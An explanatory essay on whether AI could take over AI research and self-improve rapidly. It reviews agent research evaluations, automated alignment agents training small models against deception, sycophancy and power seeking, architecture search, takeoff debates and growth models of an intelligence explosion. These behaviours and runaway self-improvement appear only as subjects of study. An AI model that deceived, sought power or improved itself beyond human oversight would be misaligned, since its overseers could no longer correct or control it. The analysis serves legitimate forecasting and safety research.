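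Both agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, though each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

This weakness matters a lot for discovering a new algorithm, because Byrnes expects the right one to look useless until shortly before it overtakes everything else. A researcher who gives up on every idea after one small test would give up on that one too. To find it, an AI would need to tell whether a test failed because the idea was bad or because the test was badly designed, and these agents couldn't do that reliably.

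Two papers are a very small sample, however, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold to check whether the original scaffold had caused the failures. They saw most of the same failures, although this agent found a dataset in which the change was real. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model properly because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Their earlier runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had gone so badly that they never sent the papers to the graders, so more reasoning reduces at least some of the weakness.

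A company could also afford a lot of failures. A thousand attempts at $3,000 each would cost $3 million plus the GPUs, which is very little for an algorithm that beats LLMs. But someone would have to recognise the one success among 999 failures. The AI reviewers were right to reject both papers, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one.

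### Research that a program can score

Success is much easier to recognise when a program can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that Anthropic tested on such problems. The agents, again based on Opus 4.8, had to train small language models to stop ten bad behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and posted their scores and code for the others to use.

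For all ten habits, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the habits, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers got one try and saw no results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so noise in the scoring will have inflated it. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers received $150, so it is much cheaper to let the agents keep trying.

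The agents mostly used already published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used an existing technique that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. In a test on sycophancy, agents with a survey of the literature closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, and agents without one closed 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference, so they apparently needed the human literature but not guidance on which part of it to pursue.

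The agents could be more original when required to be. In two further runs, an agent could test only methods that an LLM judge considered novel. On the judge's scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In longer test conversations, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse. So the agents' usual use of conventional methods doesn't prove that they can't produce original ones. But making a model less sycophantic in a new way is a much smaller achievement than inventing a new learning algorithm, and the novelty scores rest only on another LLM's judgment.

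Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet brought that version to 65% on a test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Here an AI helped train a stronger one, but people had set the training method, and Sonnet could change only the data.

Much research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment involves many "fuzzy" tasks on which humans and AIs could miss the same errors and accept a convincing but wrong result. A finished learning algorithm is easier to judge, because we can test whether it learns. But an unfinished one that can't yet do anything impressive will score badly, just as a useless one will, so an automatic score helps least at the stage where the agents in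 the shadow evaluations gave up.

### Searching for new architectures

The best-known attempt to automate the invention of neural networks is ASI-Arch. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to "linear attention". A transformer compares each piece of a text with all the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work, whereas with linear attention the work only doubles. ASI-Arch began with DeltaNet, a human design of this type. LLMs proposed a change, wrote the code, trained a small network, analysed the result and used the analysis in later proposals. After 1,773 experiments, Xu and colleagues tested about 150 designs in larger networks and counted 105 of them as state of the art.

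The first version of the paper called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared it to AlphaGo. Some readers thought this absurdly boastful and suspected that the winning designs had simply been lucky. The revised version makes milder claims, and its results suggest that the readers were partly right. Xu and colleagues trained the five best designs at 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with DeltaNet and with Mamba2, a strong human design:

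| Average gain over DeltaNet, in percentage points | Benchmarks from the search | Six new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Five best ASI-Arch designs | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 |

The winning designs' lead shrank on new benchmarks, as we would expect if luck had helped to select the winners. But Mamba2, which was not selected from this search, lost its lead too, so the new benchmarks may be harder to gain on. The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. In the same training time, DeltaNet could have learned from more text, which might have closed the gap.

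Xu and colleagues had the system turn the patterns in its best designs into general rules and apply them to three other types of network. All three improved, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

They also had an LLM judge where the ideas came from. It traced 51.7% of the ideas to a collection of about 100 papers written by humans and 38.2% to the system's own experiments, and classed 10.1% as original. In the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were original. Xu and colleagues think this is how a system should behave in such a specialised field. They may well be right if the aim is a better DeltaNet, but the low share of original ideas is discouraging for anyone who hopes the same procedure will produce a different kind of AI.

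ASI-Arch could not have found the algorithm Byrnes has in mind. Its creators chose the type of network and the training method in advance, so all 1,773 candidates were neural networks trained to predict text.

### Whether every recent architecture came from people

A sceptic might reply that people still design all the architectures that matter. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a post on a personal blog, describes several recent advances. One is mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of a very large network. Another combines transformers with designs such as Mamba, an approach that AI21, Alibaba and Microsoft have all used. The post credits these advances to human researchers and their companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also uses a human-designed close relative of DeltaNet.

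The claim that every recent advance came from people is false if the designs from ASI-Arch count as advances. It may be true of the architectures in widely used models, but outsiders can't easily check, because leading companies publish little about how they build their best models. It is also unclear whom to credit when a researcher develops an idea that an LLM suggested.

Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence about what AI systems can do now. Mixture of experts and Mamba date from 2024 or earlier, when no agent could have carried out a research project of that size, so people would have invented them whether or not the agents of 2026 can invent an architecture.

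## The argument that present trends cannot show what happens once AI improves itself

Nearly all the AI progress on record is the work of human researchers. Forecasters often draw a curve through that progress and extend it, but a seed AI would do its own research, so its progress might not follow the curve at all. Someone can hold this view and still expect deep learning to produce the seed AI. The reasoning has four steps:

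1. Human researchers made the progress we have observed, and their own intelligence stayed the same throughout.
2. A seed AI would do the research itself, so the researcher would get better whenever the AI did.
3. A curve that describes progress by unchanging researchers need not describe progress by improving ones.
4. So present trends do not show how fast or how far a seed AI would improve.

### Yudkowsky's two equations

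In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky illustrated the third step with two simple equations. Suppose researchers of fixed ability improve an AI by the same amount, m, every year. After t years they have improved it by

y = m × t

Now suppose the AI does the research, and its rate of progress is proportional to its ability:

dy/dt = m × y

The solution to this equation is exponential growth. If m is 0.5 and the AI starts at a level of 1, human researchers bring it to 6 after ten years, while the self-improving AI reaches about 148. Nobody could have predicted the second figure by extending the straight line. But the equation simply assumes that a more capable AI makes proportionally faster progress, which is close to what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

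If progress by human researchers is already exponential, putting AI in charge could have a more extreme effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the researchers who speed them up are programs running on them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years their speed would be infinite. Since that can't happen, the model must stop being accurate before then.

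Yudkowsky didn't expect real growth to follow a neat equation. Research involves bottlenecks and sudden insights, and he thought that recursion would amplify them too much for anyone to calculate the course of a takeoff. He still predicted that growth would either "flatline or blow up", because he thought a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. One reader objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions has no basis for calling a particular law of returns unlikely.

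In Bostrom's formula, progress equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the AI is to improve. While people do the research, optimisation power hardly depends on how capable the AI is. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of the optimisation power, which therefore grows as the AI improves. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. To predict the result, we would need to know how hard it is to improve AIs that nobody has built yet.

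In a 2013 report for MIRI, Yudkowsky asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and he looked for evidence in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and further gains did not seem to take natural selection progressively longer. He took this as a sign that returns don't diminish steeply near the human level. It is weak evidence about a seed AI, though, because natural selection makes improvements very differently from a researcher and didn't become any better at designing brains.

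### Hanson's and Christiano's replies

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI could rapidly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied to the argument from recursion by saying that this kind of feedback is very old. Farming fed more people, some of whom found better ways to farm, and engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Whether self-improving AI looks unprecedented or familiar depends on the concepts used to describe it. Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already tested on past growth to new ones Yudkowsky had devised for an event nobody had seen.

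Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and he thought another such change could cut the doubling time to months or even weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He argued that a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, and that a single project would have to get most of its knowledge and improvements from others, so it would be unlikely to get far ahead of them all.

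Yudkowsky answered that all the earlier feedback had passed through human brains, whose basic design nobody could change. Hanson is right that feedback alone proves little, because most technologies help to improve themselves to some extent. What may be new is how much of the research the technology could do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If that is a day's work for a researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of

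10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than present ones. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano replied to this argument. He agreed that AI would eventually cause runaway growth, but argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and that one will already speed up research a little. He therefore predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, researchers whose abilities improve gradually replace those whose abilities stay fixed, so we should see the change coming.

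One possible answer is Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which *Why AI may not foom* notes he used repeatedly in the debate with Hanson. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes 0.99 more on average, but grows if each causes 1.01. Likewise, a mediocre self-improving AI could run out of improvements after a few rounds, while a slightly better one could keep going.

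But a threshold can be forecast if someone can measure how close the process is to it. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 added uranium and graphite layer by layer, measured the neutrons as they went, and worked out in advance roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

### A growth model with a threshold

Economists have proposed a comparable measurement for AI research. It comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how little computation it takes to reach a given level of ability, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then

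growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and it is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

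growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The table shows two cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Exponent, λ − β | 0.2 | −0.15 |
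| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87 | 2^(0.15) ≈ 1.11 |
| Time for ten doublings | about 35 months | about 100 months |

At a constant rate, ten doublings would take 60 months. With r = 1.4, the AI finishes them in just over half that time, and each further doubling takes less time than the one before. With r = 0.7, AI still improves AI, but progress keeps slowing down.

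The model partly supports Yudkowsky's claim about gradual takeoff. The growth rate stays constant only if r is exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But a takeoff can be gradual without a constant growth rate. If λ − β were 0.02, the growth rate would double only after software had doubled 50 times, a roughly quadrillion-fold improvement. If it were −0.02, the growth rate would halve over the same 50 doublings. Gradual takeoff therefore requires returns within a certain range, and nobody can tell from the equation alone how likely that is.

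The model also shows why the conclusion does not follow from the third premise. Human researchers' intelligence stayed the same, but the amount of research grew because companies hired more people and bought more chips. We can estimate r by comparing those increases with the progress that followed. If effort and progress are related in the same way when AIs do the research, we can use data from human research to predict progress when AIs do it, even though the old curve no longer applies.

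It might not hold, because the model treats a better AI as if it were more researchers. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to AI research. One exceptional researcher can sometimes do what a thousand ordinary ones can't. If intelligence matters more than numbers, progress could speed up more than the model predicts.

### Estimates from past research

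Several groups have tried to find out whether r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used general software research as the closest available substitute for AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimated r for AI research itself.

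Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared the growth in papers with estimates of how quickly software in each field had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. They give a 90% probability that r for language models is between about 1.07 and 3.21. The 90% ranges for the other two fields include 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

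Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Language models rely on "residual connections", which let information skip a layer, and the idea owes much to computer vision research. A count that leaves out such research misses part of the effort behind language models. Including every vision paper would be no better, because most have nothing to do with language.

They therefore also tried a method that doesn't use papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computation grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while software efficiency in the field grew at about 1.1. They guessed that computation accounts for about 67% of research spending. This gives

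r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

which is just below the threshold. The method has its own gap, because OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r.

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if the estimates from paper counts were right. Averaging the three fields gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

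Their r is about 1.4, the same as in the first column of the table, but in that column each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. The results differ because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β, whereas r is λ/β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, becoming ten times as fast would take about 31 months instead of 17. So even a perfect estimate of r would not tell us how long the acceleration would take. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones expected the rate to less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work.

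All these estimates may also credit software with progress that came from chips. Both improved quickly in the same years, and some software helps much more at large scale. Transformers, for example, bring large gains when training uses a lot of computation and much smaller gains when it uses little. In that case, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds, which could make the true value of r higher.

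### Partial automation and limited chips

The condition r > 1 applies only if AI does all the research. Suppose AI has a share a in research effort and people have the rest, so that doubling AI labour multiplies total effort by 2^a. Growth then keeps accelerating on its own only if a × r is above 1. With r = 1.4, AI's share would have to exceed about 71%. The limit is stricter if some tasks need a person and nothing can replace those tasks. When such tasks take up 10% of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

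But that share can rise, and progress may speed up for a while just because AI takes over more tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could lead to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

The shortage of chips may be more serious, because researchers need them for experiments. Ho and Whitfill considered a case in which extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips:

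effort = chips^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If the number of chips stays fixed and the number of AI researchers doubles, research effort rises by only about 26%. An explosion then requires a third of r to exceed 1. The central estimates of r are 1.2 to 1.9, and a third of that is 0.4 to 0.63, so no explosion occurs.

Economists also use formulas in which labour is an even worse substitute for chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labour and chips start with equal weight, the formula is

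effort = (½ × labour^(−0.2) + ½ × chips^(−0.2))^(−5)

As labour increases without limit, its term goes to zero. With chips set at 1, the result approaches (½)^(−5) = 32. Such a limit would eventually stop the acceleration, but research at 30 times the present speed would still make a year's progress in about 12 days.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to find out how well labour can replace chips in AI research. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If small experiments remain informative, it may be able to. Researchers can already predict some properties of large networks from very small ones, but nobody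 knows how far this will extend to new algorithms.

A fixed supply of chips is also only an assumption. AI companies can use the money their systems earn to buy more chips, which adds another feedback loop. This loop is slower because it requires building factories and data centres, but it might sustain self-improvement that would die out on fixed hardware.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself today

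In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to compare present AI with the threshold. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their model because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. Instead, they ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more researchers or chips.

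They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is r under another name. They put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional increase in research effort when an AI gains one ECI point, which they leave as the unknown, x;
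- the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5.

So the condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15. An AI that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

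Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

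The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. It also describes only people's work, which is one input to research among several. Both points support their conclusion. The 15% threshold is much less certain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as another estimate they list suggests, and research inputs still only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. If efficiency grows only 2.5 times a year, as a lower estimate suggests, the threshold rises to about 18%. Inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

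Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They regard the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The available evidence therefore suggests that the feedback is below the threshold, but doesn't establish how far below.

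### How an acceleration could run out

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work and then gets stuck on the rest. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by almost half. Making it a million times cheaper would save hardly anything more.

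This is likely in practice, because AI agents do best at research whose results a program can quickly score. An AI might also become extremely good at improving its own training without getting much better at most other work. The loop could then accelerate within AI research long before it had much effect on medicine or the economy.

Efficiency has limits too. A reader of *Why AI may not foom* observed that if a program is already 25% efficient, it can double in efficiency only twice. That describes a well-understood routine on a particular chip well, but it may not apply to learning algorithms, because nobody knows how efficient they could be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI takes over the research. At recent rates, that would be 6 to 16 years'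 worth of AI progress. The range is an informed guess, and its size shows how little we can learn from present systems about where improvement would stop.

Ord thinks the length of each round of improvement deserves more attention. In the usual equations, every gain immediately helps to produce the next one, but in reality somebody has to design, train and test a new system first. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. He proves that ability can grow without limit before some fixed date only if generations shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date. This is impossible if there is a shortest possible generation, however large the improvement in each one.

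He finds a different course more plausible, in which generations become shorter and growth speeds up as AI takes over research. Once generations can't get any shorter, each might still improve the AI by the same percentage, and growth would continue at a constant but very high rate. Later, improvements would run out and growth would level off. Such a takeoff would not "flatline or blow up" in the way Yudkowsky described, though people living through it might not notice the difference. Research that ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would still produce a decade of progress in a year.

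### What better data could settle

AI companies could greatly reduce the uncertainty about how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of computation and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone would help very little, chips are probably the bottleneck.

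One reader of Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments would tell us much more than existing research does. He suggested studying the obstacles to automating AI research instead, such as how many examples AI systems need and whether they can keep learning while they work. But that would answer a different question. It might show whether LLMs could take over the research, which the growth model assumes, but not whether progress would then speed up.

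The choice of scale can also mislead. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line for decades. On the usual rating scale, each gain of a given number of points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the same programs have improved exponentially if we measure the odds instead. Anyone who reports that AI progress is accelerating has to explain why their scale is the right one.

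No measurement of r today can show what its value will be after AI has improved a thousandfold. Suppose r is now 1.5. If it stays there, progress keeps accelerating. If it falls steadily to zero as software becomes ten billion times more efficient, it drops below 1 once software is about 2,000 times more efficient, and progress then begins to slow. Data collected now would look the same in both cases. Ord therefore regards a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against it, but he doesn't think either is conclusive.

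If a seed AI grew out of present systems, we could use measurements of today's feedback to learn a fair amount about its first few rounds of self-improvement, but much less about the hundredth. A seed AI based on Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be even harder to predict, because it would have its own λ and β, which nobody can estimate from the history of language models.

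## The view that scaling present methods is the path

Many researchers at the leading AI companies doubt that anyone needs to discover a fundamentally new algorithm. They expect present methods, with enough computation and data, to produce an AI that improves AI. Their view combines five claims:

1. A neural network gets predictably better as its developers give it more computation, data and parameters.
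2. Large networks that learn by prediction and reinforcement acquire general abilities, beyond the tasks they practised.
3. AI research is one of the things a system with those abilities can do.
4. So the first AI that can take over AI research will be an enlarged descendant of present systems.
5. It will improve AI by helping a company to train the next model, so the thing that improves itself will be the company together with its models.

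Only the first claim comes close to being a measured law, and what researchers measured was prediction error, which isn't the same as ability.

### Where the view comes from

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described a pattern he saw in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then a general method that could use more computation overtook those programs. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep benefiting from more computation.

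Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, went further in 2020. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, which could translate and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, without specific training in either. Gwern's "scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have a type of network that scales well, they need only make it larger and train it on more data, and more sophisticated abilities will appear because they help with the training task. A small network can reduce its error by learning spelling and grammar. Many of the remaining errors concern facts, motives and arguments, so the network has to learn something about those to improve further.

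Christiano had already named this possibility "prosaic AGI" in 2016, meaning AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He was far from certain it would happen and put the chance at more than 10%. But he thought safety researchers should concentrate on it, partly because they could start at once. He also expected other kinds of AGI to use many of the same techniques, so the work would probably be useful even if scaling was not enough.

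The claim about companies comes mainly from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he reasoned that if AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. In 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs and training rules, though people had to define what they searched through. As AI takes over more of the work, each advance speeds up the next, and no single program has to rewrite itself. Drexler calls this improvement "systemic".

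He saw no role in it for a seed AI. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires an agent that can do everything. Combining these jobs in one self-modifying agent would make it harder to build, with no gain in performance. A company can also combine the experience of many copies of a system. A million self-driving cars can send data to one development centre, which trains a better driving system and installs it in all of them, so no car needs to improve itself.

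Drexler's picture fits present practice fairly well, since developers improve a released LLM by training a new version elsewhere. He was less accurate in expecting many specialised services, because the same LLM can now write code, read papers and run experiments. He also assumes, in his first premise, that AI will be able to do every human task, which Byrnes denies about LLMs. Drexler made no assumptions about which technology the AI would use, so his model would fit a company that discovered Byrnes's algorithm just as well. It therefore supports the fifth claim but not the fourth.

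### What a scaling law says

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well they predicted text. When developers divide the computation well between size and training, the error follows a simple formula:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here L is the average of the error −log p from the start of the report, C is the amount of computation, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so an error of 3.0 falls to about 2.67. This is equivalent to raising the probability the model gives every correct continuation from 5% to 7%. Halving the error would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

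So under the law, performance improves steadily but requires rapidly growing resources. People were impressed by how steady the improvement was, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. This fit Sutton's lesson, because the amount of computation mattered much more than the network's shape.

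Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that Kaplan and colleagues had been wrong about how to divide computation between model size and training text (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Given ten times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

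They traced part of the disagreement to the size of the training steps, which developers usually reduce as training proceeds. The reduction should end when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same timing for every model, so a model measured partway through looked worse than one whose training had been planned to stop there. Most of their models were also much smaller.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

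Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed a formula that separates the sources of error:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text, so enlarging the model without adding text eventually barely reduces the error.

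The formula is less reliable than its fame suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, found that the published values for its constants did not fit the reconstructed data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions were poor and got worse as the difference in computation grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating scaling laws as local descriptions of the data instead of universal theorems. Scaling laws are useful for planning the next model, but they give much less reason for confidence about a model ten thousand times larger.

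### From prediction error to research ability

Even a perfect law of prediction error could not be used to predict when a model will learn to do research, because the error is an average over all the text, and most text is routine. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rare ability, such as seeing the key step in a proof. A model without the ability gives the right token a probability of 0.1%, and a model with it gives 50%. The error on that token falls from 6.9 to 0.7, but the average error falls by only 0.0006, which is too little to notice on a graph, so the curve would look much the same whether the model acquired the ability early, late or never.

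The second claim therefore relies on other evidence, mainly that models with lower error, such as Chinchilla, have so far usually been better at many other things. The pattern is strong, but it comes from testing models, and it could fail for a particular ability.

Research judgment is a plausible exception. Published papers mostly contain finished results, with little about the bad ideas researchers spent time on or how they decided that a test had failed because the test itself was flawed. A model trained to predict papers may therefore learn to write up research better than it learns to do it. The agents in the shadow evaluations showed roughly this weakness when they gave up on their ideas too soon. Reinforcement learning could teach better judgment, but each attempt at a research project takes a long time and is hard to grade.

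LLMs have also had successes, such as AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training. METR (2026) warns that it is hard to compare such contributions with the human effort behind them, and that people mostly report the successes. These successes show that LLMs can already do some AI research, but the third claim requires them to do nearly all of it.

### Reasoning models and the trends since 2024

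Until 2024, scaling an LLM mostly meant training a larger network on more text. In September of that year, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers could now improve a model by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it compute for longer on each question.

Using more computation at the time of answering can help a model solve a problem. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Without the program, someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Long reasoning improves on independent attempts because the model can notice a mistake and use what it has learned in the next attempt.

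Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6 points a year among models without this kind of reasoning, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 and R1 models from the same base network. V3 scores 133.1. R1, which got much more reinforcement learning, scores 139.7, and that 6.6-point difference is more than the older kind of model had been gaining in a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described in February 2025 as its largest model yet, scores 137.6, well below the 142.7 of o1, a smaller-scale reasoning model.

 

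Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

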